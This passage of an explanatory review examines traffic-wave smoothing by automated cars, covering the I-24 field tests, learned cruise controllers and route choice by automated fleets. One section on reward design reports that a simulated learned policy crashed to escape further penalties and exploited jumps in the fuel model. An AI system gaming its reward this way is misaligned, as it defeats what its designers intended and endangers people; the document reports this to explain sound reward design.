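The radar also caused a problem because it can fail to detect the leader on hills and curves. If the controller then kept using the leader's last measured speed, the car could settle at too low a speed and fall too far behind for the radar to detect the leader again. Hayat and colleagues made the assumed gap grow slowly whenever the signal dropped out, so that the car would speed up and get back within range.

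### The run on Interstate 24

Hayat and colleagues tested the controller on 16 November 2022 in a Toyota RAV4, one of 100 automated cars in a larger test that week. The car drove 9.33 km towards Nashville in the morning rush hour, in the third of four lanes from the left, with a person steering. The controller could engage only above 20 mph, and a close cut-in or sudden braking ahead could switch it off. When it switched off in slow traffic, the driver followed its commands manually with help from a researcher in the passenger seat who watched a screen, so those parts of the test resembled the Arizona run with the trained driver.

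The published analysis covers one wave. Drivers ahead of the RAV4 sped up and slowed down repeatedly. The RAV4 held a fairly steady speed through part of the wave, and the cars behind it did the same. It then caught up with the slowest part of the jam and had to slow down. Speed variance, the average squared departure from the mean speed, was 19.6 m²/s² over the 1,400 metres ahead of the RAV4 and 52 percent lower, at 9.4 m²/s², over the 400 metres behind it.

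That drop in variance can't be compared directly with the ring results, because Stern and colleagues measured standard deviation, which is the square root of variance. The standard deviation on the highway fell from 4.4 to 3.1 metres per second, or 31 percent, compared with 50 to 81 percent on the ring.

The effect also faded with distance, and oscillations returned about 600 metres behind the car. The table shows the change in variance for different stretches of road.

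| Stretch behind the car | Compared with 1,400 m ahead | Compared with 400 m ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 200 m | −58% | −71% |
| 400 m | −52% | −66% |
| 600 m | −52% | −66% |
| 1,000 m | −22% | −46% |
| 1,400 m | +5% | −27% |

Hayat and colleagues could therefore have chosen a more flattering headline figure than 52 percent. But their introduction also gives a fall of 50 percent over 1.4 km behind the car, and their own results contradict that figure.

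If each car takes up about 20 metres of lane, 600 metres holds 30 cars. On that evidence, calming a whole lane would take roughly one controlled car in every 30. With one in 100, most drivers would be too far back to benefit.

### How much of the fall did the car cause?

The car probably did smooth the traffic immediately behind it. The recorded paths show it holding its speed while cars ahead did not, and a driver who follows a steady car has little reason to brake. The 52 percent figure is much less certain, because it comes from one wave and compares two groups of drivers who met that wave at different times and places.

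The wave could have been changing independently of the RAV4. Variance halves when the swings in speed shrink by about 30 percent, so a wave that weakened by that much on its own would produce the same result. A growing wave would hide part of any effect the RAV4 had. Both are possible, since the waves that Ji and colleagues traced on this road were changeable.

Hayat and colleagues compare the third lane with the leftmost lane, which had no automated car and where the wave continued through the whole stretch. The wave was therefore unlikely to have been dying out across the entire road. But they compare the lanes only by eye and give no variance for the leftmost one. Waves on this road also vary from lane to lane, so the leftmost lane is an imperfect comparison for the third.

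Lane changes complicate the figure further. A driver who gets tired of following the RAV4 and changes lanes leaves extra room behind it, which helps damp the wave in that lane, but may force someone in the next lane to brake. The measured lane then looks calmer partly because some of the disturbance has moved to the next one. Hayat and colleagues avoided using the adjacent lane as a comparison because the car might have affected it, but any disturbance caused by these lane changes would appear there.

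Cut-ins can raise or lower the figure. A car that moves into the gap takes some of the room needed to absorb the wave, which weakens the effect. If it then brakes, it also adds to the variation ahead of the RAV4, which makes the traffic behind look smoother by comparison. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports tests of its controllers against simulated cut-ins, with probabilities fitted to I-24 data.

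People may also cut in more tightly ahead of automated cars. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) compares 706 cut-ins ahead of Waymo cars with 3,172 ahead of human drivers, and finds a median gap of 7.6 metres for the Waymo cars and 9.6 metres for the human drivers. The difference may not apply to the RAV4, because it was an ordinary model and Waymo cars are easy to recognise.

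Researchers could use the I-24 camera data to largely settle whether the RAV4 caused the drop in variance. They could pick ordinary cars from the same morning, compare the traffic ahead of and behind each one in the same way, and count how often variance falls by half. If it rarely does, the RAV4 probably caused most of the drop. Repeated runs with the controller switched on and off at random would give stronger evidence.

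### Sending a car to meet a wave

Another approach is to send out a car only when a wave is coming. In jam-absorption driving, a dedicated car slows down early so that it reaches the jam's location just as the jam clears, then speeds up again. *A Review of Stop-and-Go Traffic Wave Suppression Strategies* (He, Laval and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to a popular article on a website and its first systematic analysis to 2013. He, Laval and colleagues found no field test of it on a highway, although Stern and colleagues mention a five-car demonstration on a closed course, in which the third car left a large gap and kept its speed while the first car slowed.

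The arithmetic is simple if traffic in the wave is at a standstill. The extra time spent driving slowly must equal the time the car would have spent stopped, so

time at the lower speed = time stopped × normal speed / (normal speed − lower speed)

If traffic reaches a jam at 90 km/h and would stop there for 60 seconds, an automated car can avoid stopping by slowing to 55 km/h about 2.4 km before the jam, 154 seconds before it clears. If the car slows to 35 km/h instead, it can wait until it is just under 1 km from the jam, 98 seconds before it clears.

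The slower plan is more convenient but can create a new jam. *Transforming Police-Car Swerving for Mitigating Isolated Stop-and-Go Traffic Waves* (He, 2026) simulated a single-lane road with one dispatched car and two roadside detectors. The car absorbed the wave at 55 km/h, but at 35 km/h traffic bunched up behind it and new waves formed. The plan also failed when the simulation was deliberately given too short an estimate of how long the wave would last, because the car arrived before the jam had cleared. On a road with several lanes, the car would have to hold back traffic in all of them. The idea comes from footage of a Californian police car weaving across a freeway at about 70 km/h.

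He estimates that a manoeuvre would last 30 to 160 seconds and cover 1 to 13 km. The times follow from the paper's formula, but the distances appear to be too large by a factor of 3.6, the conversion between metres per second and kilometres per hour. Covering 13 km in 160 seconds would mean driving at almost 300 km/h. With mid-range values, the formula gives 81 seconds and 1.35 km, and this shorter distance makes the plan easier to carry out than the paper suggests.

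Whether absorbing a wave would help depends on the kind of wave. He and colleagues point out that in one standard theory, absorption works only when fewer cars are arriving than the road can carry, and in that case the wave would eventually shrink without help. The case is stronger for an isolated wave with fast, dense traffic on both sides. Cars can leave such a jam at a rate up to 30 percent below what the road can carry, so removing it recovers capacity. A Dutch test reported in 2010 supports this. Variable speed limits along 14 km of the A12 motorway slowed the arriving traffic and dissolved a wave, though on other occasions they set off new ones.

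He's simulation study did not compare travel times, on the grounds that they must improve once the wave is gone. This is worth checking, because in run C of the Arizona experiment the controller more than halved the variation in speed, but slightly fewer cars got round the ring each hour.

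## Learned controllers and the test with 100 cars

People wrote the rules behind FollowerStopper and the RAV4's highway controller. In reinforcement learning, a computer finds the rule instead, by trying out a policy in simulation and adjusting it to earn a high numerical reward. At each step the policy receives an observation, such as the car's speed and the gap ahead, and chooses an action, such as an acceleration. The simulation moves all the cars and returns a reward *r*. Training aims to raise the expected value of

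*G* = *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) sets how much weight future rewards get. It has to be close to 1 here, because a driver 20 cars back may not feel the effect of a slowdown until half a minute later. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses 0.999 with one decision per second, so a reward 50 seconds away keeps 95 percent of its value. After each batch of simulated drives, training makes the actions that led to higher total rewards slightly more likely.

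### Flow and the first learned controllers

Much of the early work used Flow, open-source software from the University of California, Berkeley, that connects traffic simulators to reinforcement-learning programs. It includes simple road layouts such as a ring, a merge and a bottleneck. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) summarises the results. On the ring, even small neural networks steadied traffic at many densities, while hand-written controllers did well mainly in the conditions they were designed for. A small share of cars with learned controllers also damped traffic waves on open single-lane roads and let more traffic through in a model of the bottleneck at the San Francisco–Oakland Bay Bridge.

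In a larger simulation, of part of the I-210 freeway in California, researchers trained a policy with 10 percent of cars automated. They created waves by imposing a speed limit of 5 metres per second at the far end of the road. The policy cut average fuel use across all vehicles by 25 percent without reducing throughput (the number of cars getting through per hour). At other speed limits, it did about as well as FollowerStopper set to exactly the right speed, although its only inputs were the car's own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them. In the Arizona experiment, an observer had to choose FollowerStopper's speed.

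### A simulator made from recorded drives

Simulations of whole highways run slowly, and their traffic waves resemble those of a real road only after careful calibration. *Deploying Traffic Smoothing Cruise Controllers Learned from Trajectory Data* (Lichtle, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2022) avoids both problems by using 60 recorded drives along I-24, 772 km in all. In its simulator, the front car replays the speeds from one of these drives, followed by an automated car and then a line of simulated human drivers. The 2022 version had five of these drivers, and the version used for the 100-car test had 24.

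The front car can't react to anything behind it, but this matters little within a lane, because drivers respond mainly to the car ahead. The assumption about how the simulated people drive matters more. They follow a standard car-following rule, with settings that make waves grow whenever speeds fall below 18 metres per second (65 km/h). This is plausible for dense traffic, but experimental results differ on how often real drivers amplify waves, and an automated car brings less benefit where they don't.

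### What the reward has to include

The obvious reward function penalizes fuel use. Jang and colleagues started with that penalty and describe what happened as they added terms one version at a time.

| Reward | Result in simulation |
|---|---|
| Penalties for the automated car's own fuel use and acceleration | The car crashed to escape further penalties, and left large gaps |
| The same, plus a fixed bonus per step and a penalty for gaps outside set limits | Crashes and large gaps continued, and most versions made fuel economy worse |
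| Fuel use averaged over the car and the 24 drivers behind it | No crashes and much better fuel economy, but the car stayed at the largest gap allowed |
| The same, plus a small penalty that grew with the gap | Reasonable gaps, with fuel economy at least as good |

The policy that went on the road used this reward at each step:

*r* = 1 − *c*₁*a*² − *c*₂(*v* − *v*<sub>plan</sub>)² − *c*₃*F* − *c*₄*P*

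Here *a* is the car's acceleration, *v* its speed and *v*<sub>plan</sub> a target speed from a central server. *F* is the average fuel use of the automated car and the drivers behind it. *P* is 1 if the gap is too small or too large, and 0 otherwise. The constants *c*₁ to *c*₄ weight the terms, and the leading 1 rewards continued driving.

The acceleration term keeps the ride comfortable and discourages driving that saves fuel only in the model. A realistic model of one car's fuel use has jumps where the gears change, and a policy can exploit them by varying its speed in ways that wouldn't save fuel in any other car. The researchers therefore also smoothed the fuel model so that steady driving used the least fuel.

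Without the target-speed term, the policy could earn reward by driving too slowly, since a stationary car burns the least fuel per second. The term also brings in information from further up the road than the car's own sensors can detect.

Averaging fuel over the whole line rewards the policy for reducing the fuel used by the drivers behind. When the reward counted only the automated car's fuel, some versions saved fuel for that car but none for the line as a whole. The evidence that the whole-line term is essential is mixed. Jang and colleagues introduced it in the same version as a longer training horizon and the leader's recent speeds, so the improvement could have come from those changes. Lichtle and colleagues had earlier tried both kinds of fuel term and got better results by counting only the automated car's fuel, though with five followers instead of 24.

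The gap penalty keeps the car from tailgating or dropping far behind. In the version that controlled acceleration directly, an override forced the car to brake or speed up at the limits, and the penalty trained the policy not to rely on it. At 36 km/h the limits were 14 and 120 metres. The simulated human drivers left about 14 metres at that speed, so the policy had ample room to absorb a wave. In the weights published for that version, the penalty is 0.6 for a time step outside the limits, but only 0.18 for braking at the policy's maximum of 3 metres per second squared.

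### Driving by cruise-control button

*Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that 97 of the 100 cars were Nissan Rogues and the rest were Toyota RAV4s and Cadillac XT5s. The Rogues' internal network blocked outside commands, so the researchers built a circuit board that imitated presses of the cruise-control buttons. The policy could therefore change only the maximum speed and the following distance, which could be set to one, two or three bars (about 1.2, 1.5 or 2.0 seconds). This left the manufacturer's safety functions in control of braking. To open a gap longer than two seconds, the policy had to set a speed below that of the traffic.

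The policy also had less information than its predecessors. Its inputs were the car's speed, recent movements and current settings; the target speeds at the car's location and further ahead; and whether any vehicle was within about 80 metres. It did not receive that vehicle's distance or speed.

Before the test, the researchers compared 12 controllers in simulation, with 4 percent of cars automated. The table shows how the chosen controller performed with one of two candidate speed planners.

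| Simulated traffic | Miles per gallon | Cars per hour | Average speed (mph) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-and-go wave | 37.9 → 49.2 | 2,039 → 2,095 | 40.1 → 39.2 |
| Bottleneck | 33.6 → 34.6 | 525 → 602 | 11.6 → 12.7 |
| Free-flowing | 36.9 → 36.8 | 2,136 → 2,168 | 71.9 → 72.2 |

In the wave, the learned policy cut fuel use per mile by 23 percent, compared with 12 percent for the best version of the main hand-written alternative. At the bottleneck, cars used slightly less fuel with the hand-written controller, and almost as many got through. The learned policy had an advantage because it had trained with the same kind of simulated drivers used in the comparison.

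The chosen controller combined two policies and switched between them at 60 mph. The low-speed policy performed excellently in traffic waves but slowed free-flowing traffic from 72 mph to 47 mph, so the researchers trained a second policy for open road.

### Traffic data three minutes old

The target speeds came from a central speed planner. Its main source was INRIX, a commercial service that reports the average speed on stretches of road about half a mile long. These reports were about three minutes old. A wave moving backwards at 20 km/h covers a kilometre in that time, so the data could show a jam in a stretch it had already left. The reports also averaged speeds across all the lanes, although waves on I-24 differ from lane to lane.

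The planner corrected for the delay using speeds the test cars reported every second. It then smoothed the result so the target speed fell gradually as cars approached a jam.

Simulation suggests that a policy needs little of this information if it can measure the gap to the car ahead and that car's speed. With 4 percent of cars automated, the version that controls acceleration improved fuel economy on the drive with the most waves by 20 percent with the planner and 17 percent without it. The Rogues' policy had neither measurement, so it probably depended more on the planner.

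### Five mornings on Interstate 24

The CIRCLES consortium, a group of universities and industry partners, ran the test from 14 to 18 November 2022. It trained about 170 drivers, who steered the cars round two overlapping loops. The learned policy operated only in the westbound lanes, towards Nashville.

On Monday more than 80 cars used ordinary ACC, and five ran the learned policy as a trial. Bad weather on Tuesday left only eight experimental cars on the road. From Wednesday to Friday most of the fleet ran the learned policy. The planner was unavailable for about ten minutes on Wednesday, and its server responded slowly or not at all on Thursday. The log for Friday lists no problems.

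Drivers also had to switch the system on. Lee and colleagues report that controllers were active 38 percent of the time on Wednesday and 78 percent on Thursday. They attribute the increase to drivers becoming more comfortable and traffic information becoming more reliable. The second explanation is hard to reconcile with the server problems that Jang and colleagues report for Thursday.

The test fleet accounted for only about 1 percent of the vehicle positions recorded that week, including those of cars whose controllers were off. The share was probably higher at the peak, but the simulations used to select the controller had assumed 4 percent. Vanderbilt University's announcement at the end of the test, *AI-powered cruise control system may pave the way to fuel efficiency*, said one equipped car could influence up to 20 around it. With 1 percent of cars equipped, about four-fifths of drivers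 would still be unaffected.

### What the cameras measured

The 276 roadside cameras produced about 600,000 vehicle tracks each morning. Jang and colleagues had no comparable morning without test cars, so they compared drivers at different distances behind the nearest car with an active controller. They used data from 7 to 9 a.m. on the last three mornings and divided the distances into 50-metre bands, each with over 2.5 million data points.

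Speeds varied less and estimated fuel use was lower close behind the controlled cars. For Friday, the researchers also measured how widely speeds and accelerations were scattered among vehicles travelling below 23 metres per second (83 km/h). The measure was 10.2 for vehicles up to 300 metres behind a controlled car and 14.4 for those 300 to 600 metres behind. It grows with the square of the area over which the values are scattered, so that area was about 16 percent smaller for the closer group.

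Successful smoothing would produce this pattern, but there is another explanation. Average speed was also lower close behind the controlled cars, which Jang and colleagues attribute to the cars slowing down to open gaps. However, dense traffic is slow and has more vehicles in each 50 metres, so the bands nearest a controlled car would contain more slow traffic even if the car did nothing.

Another problem with the fuel result is that it measures fuel per second. If drivers near a controlled car went 10 percent slower and burned 10 percent less fuel per second, they would use the same amount of fuel per kilometre as everyone else. A fairer test would measure fuel per kilometre and repeat the comparison behind test cars with their controllers off.

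Comparisons between days are even weaker. Speeds were less sharply divided between stopped and fast traffic on Friday than on Tuesday, but Tuesday had bad weather. Jang and colleagues warn that traffic varies too much from day to day for such comparisons to measure the effect on fuel use.

Lee and colleagues mapped fuel use per unit of distance along the road and over the morning. Waves were still clearly visible, as they had expected with so few controlled cars. Their evidence that the cars helped comes from individual episodes. One wave on Wednesday weakened after two active cars passed through, grew after four inactive cars did, and weakened again after several more active ones. That same morning, fuel use was high in one area while every controller there was off. These episodes are suggestive, but waves on this road also change on their own, and drivers may have switched the system off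 because traffic was bad.

### The figure of 15 to 20 percent

Secondary accounts report energy savings of 15 to 20 percent around the controlled cars in the test. brainai-pro's *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), a summary page, gives this figure and cites a Berkeley AI Research blog post of 25 March 2025 as its source. Jang and colleagues give no percentage for fuel saved on the road, and the 9 percent gain in their conclusion comes from simulation.

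The figure most likely comes from the comparison by distance, since that is the main analysis of fuel use near the cars. If so, the baseline is other drivers on the same mornings who were further behind a controlled car. The figure would then be a difference in fuel use between two groups in different traffic, and the controlled cars may have caused only part of that difference, or none of it.

It would also apply only to traffic near the controlled cars. If the 20 cars behind each controlled car used 15 to 20 percent less fuel, and 1 percent of cars were controlled, traffic as a whole would use about 3 to 4 percent less. The data suggest that traffic was calmer close behind the controlled cars, but they don't yet establish how much fuel the fleet saved.

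### When people fill the gap

Drivers in the next lane can take the space that an automated car needs to absorb waves. Suppose an automated car travelling at 36 km/h has a 60-metre gap in front of it. A driver moves in and follows the car ahead at 14 metres. With 5 metres taken up by the new car, the automated car has 41 metres left, and after a second such cut-in it has 22. It can then absorb only small waves, unless it slows down to rebuild the gap. Recovering the space lost to one cut-in delays everyone behind by about two seconds. The total delay across both lanes may be small, because the driver who cut in freed space in the other lane, but people stuck behind the automated car have a reason to resent it.

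The first version of the simulator left this out. Lichtle and colleagues discarded their recordings of the cars ahead of the instrumented one because some of those cars had cut in, and whether a driver cuts in probably depends on the gap. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* added cut-ins for evaluation but not for training, with a probability that depended on the gap and the leader's speed. The table gives the improvement in miles per gallon over a line of simulated human drivers.

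| Recorded drive | 4% automated, no lane changes | 4%, with lane changes | 10%, no lane changes | 10%, with lane changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (mostly free-flowing) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 7.3% | 8.4% |
| 5 | 17.1% | 8.4% | 22.6% | 15.8% |
| 6 (many waves) | 20.0% | 15.4% | 29.0% | 18.6% |
| Average of all six | 11.1% | 9.2% | 16.6% | 13.8% |

With lane changes, the policy kept more than four-fifths of its benefit on average, but it lost the most on the two drives where it had helped most. On drive 6, automating 10 percent of cars gave slightly worse results with lane changes than automating 4 percent did without them. Drive 1 showed small gains, possibly because cut-ins create new disturbances for the automated cars to smooth. Throughput also improved as people filled the gaps, though on drive 6 it was still 5 percent lower than without automated cars.

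These results may be optimistic. The simulated road has only one lane, so the simulation adds cars that cut in without modeling what happens in the lanes they left. People also rarely leave very long gaps in slow traffic, so the cut-in probabilities are probably least reliable for the long gaps that the policy creates.

In an earlier road test, in August 2021, Lichtle and colleagues sent four automated RAV4s and seven human-driven cars onto I-24 in one line. Other drivers moved in and out of the line, but the cars' sensors couldn't count them. When the researchers replayed the drives in simulation, the automated car kept a time gap of about three seconds, as it had on the road. The simulator therefore reproduced the car's response to cut-ins, but because the replay copied the timing of the real ones, it didn't test whether the simulator could predict how often people would cut in.

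In the 100-car test, the policy on the Rogues could not detect most cut-ins directly. Its signal for a vehicle ahead was the same at 15 metres as at 70, so it could respond only to the change in its car's speed as the ordinary ACC restored the gap. Researchers should be able to use the camera recordings to count cut-ins ahead of active, inactive and ordinary cars, and to fit a simulator to those counts.

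Training on varied simulations is a common way to prepare a policy for the road, but the benefit depends on what varies. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) uses wave damping as a test case, with simulated cars that differ in mass, air resistance, engine response and tyre grip. This prepares a policy for an unfamiliar car, but a policy that leaves long gaps in rush-hour traffic also needs training with neighbours who differ in how readily they move into those gaps.

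## How route choice by automated fleets can slow everyone down

Software that controls a car can steady traffic and also choose the car's route. A company that runs thousands of automated cars can choose routes for all of them at once. The effect on other drivers depends on the company's aim, how many of the cars on the road it controls, and how people respond.

Suppose 2,000 cars drive from the same suburb to the same city centre every morning, and two roads connect them. Road A always takes 20 minutes. Road B takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every 100 cars on it. While B is quicker, drivers on A have a reason to switch. Traffic reaches an equilibrium when 1,000 cars are on B, because both roads then take 20 minutes.

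If 500 of the drivers on B moved to A, their own trips would still take 20 minutes, but B would take only 15. The average over all 2,000 cars would fall to 18.75 minutes, which is the lowest possible.

Drivers don't reach this split by themselves because they ignore the delay they cause others. When 1,000 cars are on B, one more adds a hundredth of a minute to each of their trips, or 10 minutes in total. When only 500 are on B, one more car spends 15 minutes there and adds 5 minutes in total to the others' trips. The sum is 20 minutes, the same as a trip on A, so moving a car from either route to the other no longer reduces total travel time.

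The price of anarchy is the ratio of total travel time at equilibrium to the lowest possible total. Here it is 20 divided by 18.75, or about 1.07, so selfish route choice makes the average trip take about 7 percent longer than necessary.

### How large a fleet has to be

If one operator chooses the routes for 40 percent of the cars and wants the best result for everyone, it keeps all 800 of its cars off B. The other 1,200 cars have human drivers, who switch to B for as long as it is quicker. A thousand of them end up there, and every trip takes 20 minutes again.

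If the operator controls 60 percent of the cars, it has 1,200, and people drive the other 800. When the whole fleet stays on A, all the people take B in 18 minutes, and no human drivers remain on A who could switch to B. The average over all cars falls to 19.2 minutes.

An operator that serves only its own customers would use B a little. With 800 people on it, B is two minutes quicker than A, but each fleet car sent there slows the other fleet cars on B. If the operator sends *y* cars, its customers save *y*(2 − *y*/100) minutes in total, which is largest when *y* is 100. B then carries 900 cars and takes 19 minutes.

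| Fleet share and aim | Cars on B | Average for people (minutes) | Average for fleet customers | Average for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, either aim | 1,000 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 60%, public-spirited | 800 | 18 | 20 | 19.2 |
| 60%, self-serving | 900 | 19 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| 75%, public-spirited | 500 | 15 | 20 | 18.75 |
| 75%, self-serving | 750 | 17.5 | 19.6 | 19.1 |
| 90%, public-spirited | 500 | 15 | 19.2 | 18.75 |
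| 90%, self-serving | 600 | 16 | 19.1 | 18.8 |

In this example, a fleet has no effect until it controls half the cars. A fleet routed to minimize everyone's travel time achieves the lowest possible total when it controls 75 percent of the cars, while a fleet routed to minimize only its own travel time must control every car to do so.

Toso, Parise and colleagues (2024), in *On the impact of coordinated fleets size on traffic efficiency*, prove a general version of the threshold for self-serving fleets on any network with one origin and one destination. If, at some share of traffic, the fleet uses only routes that individual drivers also use, then total delay at every smaller share is the same as with no fleet. Those routes must be as quick as any other, or the individual drivers would leave them, so a fleet car that started choosing for itself would have no reason to move. On parallel roads,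 under certain assumptions about how delay grows with traffic, they also prove that a larger fleet never increases total delay. This doesn't hold on all networks, and they cite earlier work in which fleets reduced efficiency when trips had several origins and destinations.

The threshold can be much lower if people aren't using the slower road. Suppose only 900 cars make the trip. They all use B, which takes 19 minutes, and A is empty. A self-serving operator with 90 of the cars would leave them on B, but a public-spirited one could send them along A. Their trips would take a minute longer, but B would drop to 18.1 minutes, and no one would switch to B because everyone else is already there. The average would fall to about 18.3 minutes.

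This may help explain why *The Penetration Rate Effect of Connected and Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2019) finds that even a small share of automated vehicles, routed to reduce total travel time, has a significant effect in simulated networks. The minimum share needed to have an effect depends on the roads and on demand, so a figure from one city is a poor guide to another. Sharma and Williamson (2009) study how to find this minimum in *Stackelberg thresholds in network routing games or the value of altruism*.

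Automated taxis are unlikely to make up half the traffic on a major road soon, but Toso and colleagues also have navigation apps in mind, which already advise many human drivers. An app company could pass the threshold long before half the cars were automated if enough drivers followed its directions.

### Who gains from a fleet's restraint

In every table row above the threshold, individual drivers gain more than the fleet's customers. The model has individual drivers always take the quickest route, so a fleet whose customers make the same trip can't give those customers a shorter average travel time.

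A large fleet would therefore struggle to keep its customers. At a 60 percent share, customers of the public-spirited fleet could each save two minutes by driving themselves. Each one who leaves adds a car to B, and customers gain by leaving until the fleet is down to half the cars and every trip takes 20 minutes again. The self-serving fleet has the same problem on a smaller scale. An operator would have to keep its customers with low fares or convenience, or a city would have to pay the operator for the benefit to everyone else.

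*The Futility of Being Selfish* (2020) finds a similar pattern in a model where a central system recommends the best routes. Drivers who ignore it can gain while they are few, but they lose as their numbers grow. In the two-road example, if 100 drivers switch from A to B when traffic is at the best split, B takes 16 minutes. Each of them saves four minutes, while the 500 drivers already on B each lose one. If all 1,500 drivers on A switched on the same morning, B would take 30 minutes.

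A toll could achieve the best split without a fleet. If the toll on B were worth five minutes of a driver's time, drivers would stop switching to B at 500 cars, which is the best split whatever share of cars is automated. The toll would cancel the time drivers save on B, so whether they benefit depends on how the city spends the revenue.

### When closer following increases delay

Automated cars might also reduce congestion without any coordination, by following each other more closely so that each road can carry more of them, but even this can fail in the two-road example. Suppose all 2,000 cars are automated, each takes its own fastest route, and each needs half as much room, so that B slows by one minute per 200 cars. All 2,000 cars then use B, which takes 20 minutes, and the extra capacity saves no one any time.

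Mehr and Horowitz (2019), in *How Will the Presence of Autonomous Vehicles Affect the Equilibrium State*, show that raising the share of automated cars can increase total delay. They assume that automated cars need no more room than human-driven ones and that every car chooses its route selfishly. Under these assumptions, total delay can't rise if all cars have the same origin and destination and automation raises the capacity of every road by the same proportion, but it can rise if either condition fails. When both hold, an automated car counts as the same fraction of an ordinary car on every road, so automating more cars has the same effect on delay as removing some from the road.

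One of their examples has three towns, A, B and C. The delay on the road from A to B equals the amount of traffic on it, and the same is true from B to C. The direct road from A to C has a delay of 90 plus its traffic. Drivers going from A to C can take the direct road or go through B. Automating all the cars that travel from A to B, so that each needs a quarter of the room, gives these results, calculated from the parameters in the paper:

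| Trip | Amount of traffic | Delay before | Delay after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 17 | 18 | 9.5 |
| A to C | 20 | 109 | 104.75 |
| B to C | 90 | 91 | 95.25 |
| Total (traffic × delay) | | 10,676 | 10,829 |

The quicker road from A to B attracts drivers going on to C, who add to the traffic on the road from B to C, where most people are travelling. Total delay rises by 1.4 percent. Mehr and Horowitz point out that this could happen if a wealthy neighbourhood adopted automated cars first. They also prove a limit for networks in which automation raises every road's capacity by the same proportion. If delay grows linearly with traffic, as it does in this example, automation can't increase total delay by more than a third.

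In another example, all drivers have the same origin and destination, but automation adds more capacity to some roads than to others. Two routes each combine a short road that clogs easily with a long one that doesn't, and a shortcut lets drivers use both short roads and avoid the long ones. When automation adds capacity to the shortcut, more drivers take it and overload the short roads. This is a version of Braess's paradox, in which adding a road to a network slows everyone down. The paper reports that automating a tenth of the cars raises total delay by 2.8 percent, from 504.3 to 518.6.

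That figure probably overstates the danger. The reported totals match a shortcut whose capacity grows 50 times with full automation, but the printed parameters only double it, and the paper elsewhere puts the largest likely gain at about threefold. If the shortcut's capacity doubles, the total rises by at most 0.4 percent. In another example, full automation slows traffic even though every road gains capacity. This result also seems to need the fiftyfold gain, and with a doubling the total falls slightly. The paradox is mathematically sound, but these examples give little reason to expect a large effect.

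The layout of the roads matters for altruistic cars too, meaning cars that take account of the congestion they cause. *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* (2024) proves that raising the share of altruistic cars never increases total delay if every driver can use every route and the roads join only end to end or side by side, with no shortcut between routes.

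### Learning to steer people

Mehr and Horowitz let automated cars choose their own routes, so their result doesn't show what a coordinated fleet could do on the same roads. Kolarich and Mehr (2022) partly address this in *Stackelberg Routing of Autonomous Cars in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks*, where a planner routes the automated cars first and people then react. For a network of any shape in which delay increases linearly with traffic, they prove an upper bound on the price of anarchy. This bound limits the worst case but doesn't predict delays on a particular day.

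Lazar, Bıyık and colleagues (2019), in *Learning How to Dynamically Route Autonomous Vehicles on Shared Roads*, studied traffic that changes from minute to minute. A central controller tracks how many automated and human-driven cars are on every stretch of road and which lanes accidents have closed. Every simulated minute, it decides what fraction of the automated cars entering the network should take each route. Human drivers gradually shift towards routes that seem quicker. The controller is trained by reinforcement learning to get everyone to their destinations, with a penalty for every car still in the network.

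In most of the tests, 60 percent of the cars were automated. One network represented three highway routes from downtown Los Angeles to the San Fernando Valley, with traffic at 95 percent of capacity. When every car chose the fastest route for itself, cars used the longest route only after an accident or a jam had slowed the others, and the queue to enter the network kept growing. The learned policy sent automated cars along the longest route earlier. The queue stayed stable, and the number of cars in the network came close to the lowest possible at equilibrium. The policy also kept queues stable when accidents happened, and on a larger network with four origin-destination pairs.

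The benefit is far larger than the 7 percent at stake in the two-road example because the simulation includes queues. When more cars arrive than the roads in use can carry, the wait grows every minute, so a small improvement in how traffic uses the roads can prevent a very long delay. The selfish traffic contained the same share of automated cars, so the policy's advantage came from routing and not from automated cars following each other more closely.

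Unlike a real controller, the simulated one could count every car, and every automated car obeyed it. Lazar and colleagues assumed that automated cars follow one second behind the car ahead and human drivers follow two seconds behind, although commercial cruise control often leaves more than one second. When only 40 or 50 percent of cars were automated, the same traffic exceeded the capacity of the simulated roads, and the queue kept growing even with the best routing. Training took 40 million simulated minutes, or about 76 years of traffic, so the policy would have to learn in a simulator whose drivers respond much as real ones do.

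### Fleets that learn while people adapt

If the simulator isn't good enough, automated cars have to learn partly on real roads, where their mistakes delay other people. Psarou, Akman and colleagues (2025) simulated this in *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions*, with 22 drivers who choose between two routes every day. Drivers on the shorter route have to give way where the two meet. There are two equilibria, one where everyone takes the shorter route and the average trip lasts 53.1 seconds, and one where everyone takes the longer route and it lasts 65.9 seconds.

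A single automated car quickly learned to do what the others did, whichever algorithm it used. The researchers then replaced ten of the drivers with automated cars that learned at the same time, each trying to shorten its own trip. Each car's best route now depended on what the other nine were trying that day. Five of the seven algorithms never settled on a good policy, and their cars chose routes almost at random. When traffic had started in the better equilibrium, these five raised the average trip time for all vehicles to between 67.0 and 71.8 seconds, an increase of 26 to 35 percent. The other two algorithms settled, but the researchers ran the training for 8,000 simulated days, about 22 years of commuting. Some algorithms began to fail with only three to five learning cars.

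Sometimes the delays fall mainly on the automated cars. When the traffic started in the worse equilibrium, their trips took 77.5 to 84.2 seconds under the algorithms that failed to settle, compared with 69.9 under the two that succeeded, while people's trips were slightly shorter.

Even the successful algorithms did badly once people could also switch routes. When traffic started at the better equilibrium, it shifted towards the worse one, and people's trips averaged 74.1 seconds with one algorithm and 78.0 with the other. This result depends on a crude model in which people switched routes with a probability of 10 percent. Real commuters would be more likely to switch after a slow trip than a quick one, which might bring them back to the better route. Letting the cars learn centrally didn't reliably help either. People's trips averaged 83.9 seconds when traffic started at the better equilibrium.

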